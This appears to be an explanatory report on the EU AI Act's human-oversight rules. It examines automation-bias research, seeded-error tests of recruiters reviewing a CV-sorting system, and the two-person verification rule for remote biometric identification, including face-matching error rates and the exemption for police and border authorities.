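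Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The discrimination against men disappeared when they used the fair AI. When they used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women instead, and Italian applicants lost out too. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

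Yet they did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. For an employer, this means that recruiters can ignore much of a system's useful advice and still adopt its discrimination. The findings also suggest that a warning may achieve little, though this one was about discrimination, not over-reliance.

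Overseers' judgment also seems to depend on when they see the AI's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This supports hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read the CV.

None of these experiments measures oversight of a system in everyday use. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the physicians' cases, whereas a decent CV-sorter might be wrong 2% of the time. People who almost never see an error may stop looking for one, so catch rates in everyday use could be lower. They could also be higher, because a recruiter can phone an applicant or ask a colleague, and faces the consequences of a bad hire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias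 appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. An employer therefore can't estimate its recruiters' catch rate from a study of radiologists.

### Green's objection

A rule that requires human overseers might do more harm than good if they often miss errors, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), Green thinks such policies assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Where they can't, the reviewer corrects little, but the agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard, which makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt. The agency can also use the reviewer to avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm.

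Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Even so, a combination that falls short of the better one can still outperform the other. Where people alone were better than the AI, combining them produced gains. Oversight is therefore most promising where the recruiter has information that the system lacks.

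One reply to Green is that the AI Act does not let a provider use oversight to excuse a bad system, because the system must also meet the Act's other requirements. That answers the legal part of the objection, but in practice most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so a weak product could still go unnoticed behind a reassuring paragraph about human review.

An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article concludes that the Act should require tests of human oversight. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) recommends using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent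 harm in the case at hand. Levitina wants employers to set standards for reviewers' skills and performance, and to keep assessing how effective the reviewers are.

Green proposes a similar remedy, under which an agency would have to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and win public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Green and those who would keep human oversight largely agree that someone should test the overseers.

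Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that a regulator can verify overseers' ability to catch errors. An inspector can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but the ability itself doesn't show in the output and fades when the system is good. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a provider can vouch for this ability only by promising to pay when things go wrong. That seems too pessimistic, because an employer can observe at least part of it directly by giving overseers errors to find.

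### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, overseers review a set of outputs that includes some known to be wrong. AESIA calls this "forced error" and recommends that the provider build the function and that the deployer use it before launch and again in training. AESIA would allow the function only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could become a real error.

The supermarket chain could run the test like this:

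1. Collect past applications on which experienced recruiters agree who should and shouldn't be on the shortlist.
2. Make some of the system's outputs wrong, for instance by rejecting an applicant who meets every requirement.
3. Mix these with correct outputs and give recruiters their usual screen and their usual time per case, without saying how many errors there are.
4. Count how many wrong outputs each recruiter corrects (the catch rate) and how many correct ones they wrongly change (the false-override rate).

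Suppose a recruiter reviews 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. They correct 12 of the 20, a catch rate of 60%, and wrongly change 9 of the 180 correct ones, a false-override rate of 5%. The number of errors falls from 20 to 17 (8 missed and 9 new), so the recruiter seems to help slightly.

Now suppose the same recruiter reviews 10,000 real cases, and the system's output is wrong in 200 of them. At the same rates, the recruiter corrects 120 errors and misses 80, but also wrongly changes 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 490 errors. The total number of errors rises from 200 to 570.

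The recruiter hasn't changed, but errors are much rarer in live use (2%) than in the test (10%), which leaves far more correct outputs to spoil. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > false-override rate × share that are correct

In live use, the left side is 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2%, and the right side is 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%. At this catch rate, the recruiter would have to override fewer than about 1.2% of correct outputs to fix more errors than they introduce.

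A test with 20 seeded errors is small, so the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 39% to 78%. The interval for the false-override rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.2%. Even at the favourable end of both, the recruiter would correct 156 errors and add about 260, so the conclusion still holds. The chain would need roughly 90 seeded errors to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points either way. It could pool results from several recruiters, but the average might hide one who catches nothing.

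Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. This recruiter does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about four times as serious as a wrong change (490 divided by 120). A missed error may be that much worse when a doctor is checking for insulin overdoses. That is harder to argue in hiring, where either mistake can keep a qualified applicant from getting an interview.

Employers may be tempted to use the number of overrides as a shortcut, since the log already records it. It proves very little, as four recruiters reviewing the same 10,000 cases would show:

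| Recruiter | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Finds every error and changes nothing else | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 200 cases at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| The recruiter in the example | 610 | 120 | 490 | 570 |

The second and third recruiters override the system the same number of times but get opposite results. An override count near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the CVs. The first recruiter leaves fewer errors than the recruiter in the example, but would provide no protection if an update made the system much worse.

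Seeded errors also require a known right answer, which hiring often lacks. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider who treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal. A recruiter might reasonably see no unfairness in such a small group, and EU discrimination law does not use a fixed percentage to decide the question. The chain therefore needs to monitor selection rates across many vacancies as well as test individual recruiters.

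Another weakness is that people look harder when they know they are being tested. To address this, airport X-ray software inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that they were fictitious. A chain could put fictitious applicants into the ordinary queue, as long as they never take a real applicant's place on the shortlist. That departs from AESIA's advice, but it would measure attention on a normal working day.

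### Checklists and empirical tests

Article 26 doesn't specify how a deployer should prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper without new data, compares two approaches. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been made aware of over-trust, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

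Checklists cost little, but a company can meet every item on one while its recruiters still miss errors. Empirical tests measure whether recruiters catch errors, but they need people who can design and interpret them, and findings from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

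That order seems to give the checklist too much weight, since the physicians in Pakistan would have passed the item on training. A checklist can confirm that recruiters are allowed to change the ranking, can open rejected applications and have enough time for each case, but only a test can show whether they catch errors. A basic test needs little more than old applications and a few days of staff time. The chain should repeat it after a major update, when new recruiters start or when the workload rises.

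Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. Neither Article 26 nor AESIA's guide sets a minimum catch rate. A chain that wants its test to convince an inspector should therefore write down, before it sees the results, what catch rates it will accept and what it will do if recruiters fall short.

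## Checking a biometric identification: the two-person rule

Article 14(5) requires at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, to check the output of a remote biometric identification system. Deployers of other high-risk systems can decide how many people check an output.

### Which systems the rule covers

In the Act, biometric identification means automatically recognising human features to establish who someone is, by comparing their data with a database of individuals. It is remote when the people being identified take no active part, typically because the system works at a distance. A football club uses remote biometric identification if its cameras compare arriving fans with a list of banned supporters, though data protection law may not allow this.

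Unlocking a phone with face recognition falls outside the rule. The phone compares the user's face with the one its owner enrolled, and Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

AESIA's guide defines "identification" more narrowly than the Act does. It reserves the term for searches of a whole population, and calls a search within a limited, preselected group "recognition", with building access and phone unlocking as examples. The Act has no such size limit, so searching a club's list of 300 banned supporters counts as identification, although a club that followed AESIA might think the list too short. prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, gives the comparison of passers-by with a watchlist as an example of biometric identification.

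An office entry system that compares the person at the door with 500 staff photos is harder to classify. It searches a database, but employees take an active part by stepping up to the camera, so the system is probably not remote.

### From alert to action

Paragraph 5 works through the oversight measures in paragraph 3, so the provider has to build or specify the check and the deployer has to staff it. At the stadium it could run like this:

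1. The software finds a possible match and holds it. The stewards at the gate see nothing yet.
2. A trained reviewer compares the camera image with the photo on the list and records "same person", "different people" or "cannot tell".
3. Another reviewer does the same without seeing that answer.
4. If both confirm the match, the software releases the alert and a steward may approach the fan. Otherwise the club does nothing.
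5. The log records who the reviewers were.

AESIA treats the check as a procedure within the governance model. The draft oversight standard may go further, since DIN's contents list includes a clause headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Technically blocking unreviewed alerts is safer than relying on a procedure, because a steward who has seen an alert will probably look out for the fan regardless of the rules.

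Article 12(3), as enacted in 2024, requires the log to record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require their verdicts. With names alone, the club could prove that two people took part but not that they judged separately. The club should therefore also log each verdict, when it was given, and whether the reviewer could see the other's answer. It should log rejected matches too, since they show whether reviewers ever disagree with the system.

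### What "separately" requires

The Commission's 2021 proposal required two people to verify and confirm each identification. The final text also includes the word "separately", which the Council added in 2022, and the requirement that both people have the necessary competence, training and authority, which Parliament added in 2023.

The Act doesn't define "separately" or settle whether one reviewer may see the other's verdict. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the person operating the system, and that automatically recording their separate verifications in the log could be enough. On a lenient reading, two people could each click to confirm the identification, even if the second had seen the first's verdict. A provider would still be wise to hide the first verdict, because a second opinion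 based on the first adds little protection and the draft standard has a clause headed "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms".

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of faces matched, sometimes showing them a previous decision. Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of non-matching pairs when they saw no label, 25% when the label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people". The effect was the same whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a human. The labels did not measurably change their ability to tell faces apart, but the "same person" label led them to accept less resemblance as a match, so telling reviewers to look harder may not help.

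In a two-person check, this bias would nearly always work against the fan. If the first reviewer rejects a match, the case can end there, so a second reviewer who sees earlier verdicts will mostly see "same person".

Forensic scientists have argued about the same problem for years. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call verification by an examiner who knows the first conclusion "worse than ineffective", because it looks like independent agreement. They cite a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first examiner's conclusion. This effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study shows that examiners defer to each other but not how many errors blind checking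 would catch.

Reviewers can sometimes guess the earlier verdict even when the screen hides it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how people recognise low-resolution faces, describes police workflows in which a second examiner may receive only the candidate whom the first one picked. The second examiner can then guess the verdict from the arrival of the case. The stadium's reviewers have a similar problem, because they see only pairs that the software has matched. The club could mix in pairs that the software rejected, so that reviewers can't infer its answer from a pair's presence in the queue.

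Reviewers should also not see a suspect's history. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people saw a perpetrator's face and three candidates, none of whom was the perpetrator. Participants most often picked the candidate the researchers had randomly given a record of similar crimes.

It is harder to decide whether to show reviewers the software's similarity score. In the same experiment, randomly assigned scores changed how alike people thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* recommends always showing the score, because users who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became biased towards accepting matches faster and more strongly. The two findings are compatible if reviewers record their own judgement before seeing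 the score.

### How often reviewers are wrong

People are bad at matching the faces of strangers, and software makes the task harder by searching large databases for lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on lists of eight faces selected by the office's software. Staff had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, which face it was. Those who reviewed such lists in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained students. Seven specialist examiners were right 69% of the time. Years of service made no difference, which is a reason to assess the "competence" required by paragraph 5 through testing rather than infer it from a job title.

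The passport photos of adults were nearly ten years apart on average, and the software is now old. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used four current commercial algorithms and good-quality photos. They showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, most of them false matches, without revealing the software's verdict. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that appear only at looser security settings and 21% of those that also appear at stricter ones. A strict setting removes the easy mistakes and leaves the close lookalikes. At stricter settings, the share accepted also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a buyer should test reviewers on errors made by the product it plans to use.

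Loosening the setting to make reviewers' task easier would still be a mistake, because more false matches would get past them. In a million comparisons of different people, a system set to allow one false match in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alerts, and one set to allow one in 100,000 would produce about 10. At the rates Edakoth and colleagues measured, one reviewer would wrongly accept roughly 90 of the 1,000 and about 2 of the 10.

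Reviewers in that study also recognised only 67% of the true matches, perhaps partly because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which encouraged them to answer "different". But missed matches are common elsewhere too. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that people assisted by a simulated system were on average less accurate than the system alone, because they overturned its correct decisions or failed to correct its errors.

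Working in pairs helps, though the best-known evidence comes from joint decisions, not the separate verification that paragraph 5 requires. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students discuss each pair of faces and give a joint answer. In their harder test, pairs scored 86.7%, compared with 80.6% for the better partner working alone beforehand. The weaker partners also did better on their own afterwards. A deployer could therefore use paired discussion in training, but not in the check itself, where reviewers must verify separately.

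*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to separate verification. It averaged the ratings students gave independently on a simulated passport task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average student scored 0.873 and teams of three scored 0.941. But averaging lets a confident reviewer outweigh a doubtful one, whereas paragraph 5 requires both to confirm the identification.

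### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the software raises 100 false alerts, and a single reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them. Twenty innocent fans are then stopped at the gate. If a second reviewer has the same error rate and makes mistakes independently, they confirm 20% of those 20, which leaves 4. The general formula is:

share of false alerts passed = first reviewer's error rate × share of those errors that the second reviewer repeats

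If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first one's 20 mistakes, 12 false alerts pass instead of 4. The rule also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, one reviewer confirms 90 out of 100, while two independent reviewers both confirm 81.

| Arrangement | False alerts confirmed, of 100 | True matches confirmed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
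| One reviewer | 20 | 90 |
| Two independent reviewers | 4 | 81 |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating 60% of the first's wrong confirmations | 12 | 81 or more, if the second also tends to agree on true matches |
| Two independent reviewers, with a third deciding when they disagree | 10 | 97 |

The 20% is realistic, since the students in Balsdon and colleagues' study averaged 20.8% false alarms. The 60% is a pessimistic assumption, since a "same person" label in Howard and colleagues' experiment raised wrong acceptances only from 19% to 25%, though those volunteers had no senior colleague to contradict.

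Even reviewers who never see each other's answers will share some mistakes, because almost everyone misjudges some faces. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second examiner working blind would repeat 19% of the first one's missed matches. The examiners missed 8.8% of matches overall, so an examiner was about twice as likely to miss a match that a colleague had missed. If reviewers repeat each other's wrong confirmations of faces to the same degree, about 8 false alerts would pass instead of 4.

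The table's last row shows the effect of a loophole. Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to confirm a match but has no rule for what happens when one refuses. A club could ask a third person and act if that person agrees. This recovers most of the lost true matches, but it lets through more than twice as many false alerts as two independent reviewers would. A deployer that keeps asking until two people agree arguably complies with the paragraph's wording while defeating its purpose.

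### The exemption for police and border authorities

In 2022, the Council added the exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate, and the only reason Recital 73 gives for it is the "specificities" of those areas.

The best argument for exempting police and border authorities from the rule is that requiring a second confirmation loses some true matches. If police are looking for an abducted child, a rule that lowers confirmed sightings from 90 to 81 in 100 could do serious harm. Speed also matters, and a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But the two reviewers may belong to different organisations, so the post could send the images to a colleague elsewhere. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also found that people rely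 more on the software when they are under time pressure, which makes a lone reviewer less reliable.

The exemption is also much wider than these cases, since it isn't limited to emergencies and the Act gives no test for what is disproportionate. It covers the uses in which a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, and police searches of large databases tend to need the strict settings at which Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers did worst. Police and border authorities are probably the main users of these systems, because data protection law restricts private use of biometric identification, so a broad exemption could mean that the rule binds few deployers.

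*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. It also cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. Software had matched security footage to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft in person had then picked him out of a photo line-up. The line-up was a weak check on the match because software chooses a candidate who resembles the culprit, and a witness is likely to choose him for the same reason.

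Under the Act as enacted in 2024, European police who use the exemption would still face other limits. Article 5 bans live remote identification in public places for law enforcement, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police need authorisation from a court or independent authority, which they must request within 24 hours if the case is too urgent to wait. When police search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) requires authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It also bans untargeted searches and requires police to document each use.

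Article 26(10) does not require authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led to Williams was of this type. Decisions with adverse legal effects still cannot be based solely on the system's output in such a case, but a police force might be able to argue that review by one person, however careless, meets that requirement. An asylum office's system is subject to even fewer safeguards, because these rules in Articles 5 and 26(10) concern law enforcement, though the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

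No authority needs the exemption before December 2027, though a legislature can provide for it earlier. A police force that wants to rely on it will have to point to a law that treats requiring two reviewers as disproportionate, and can't rely on its own view that it is.
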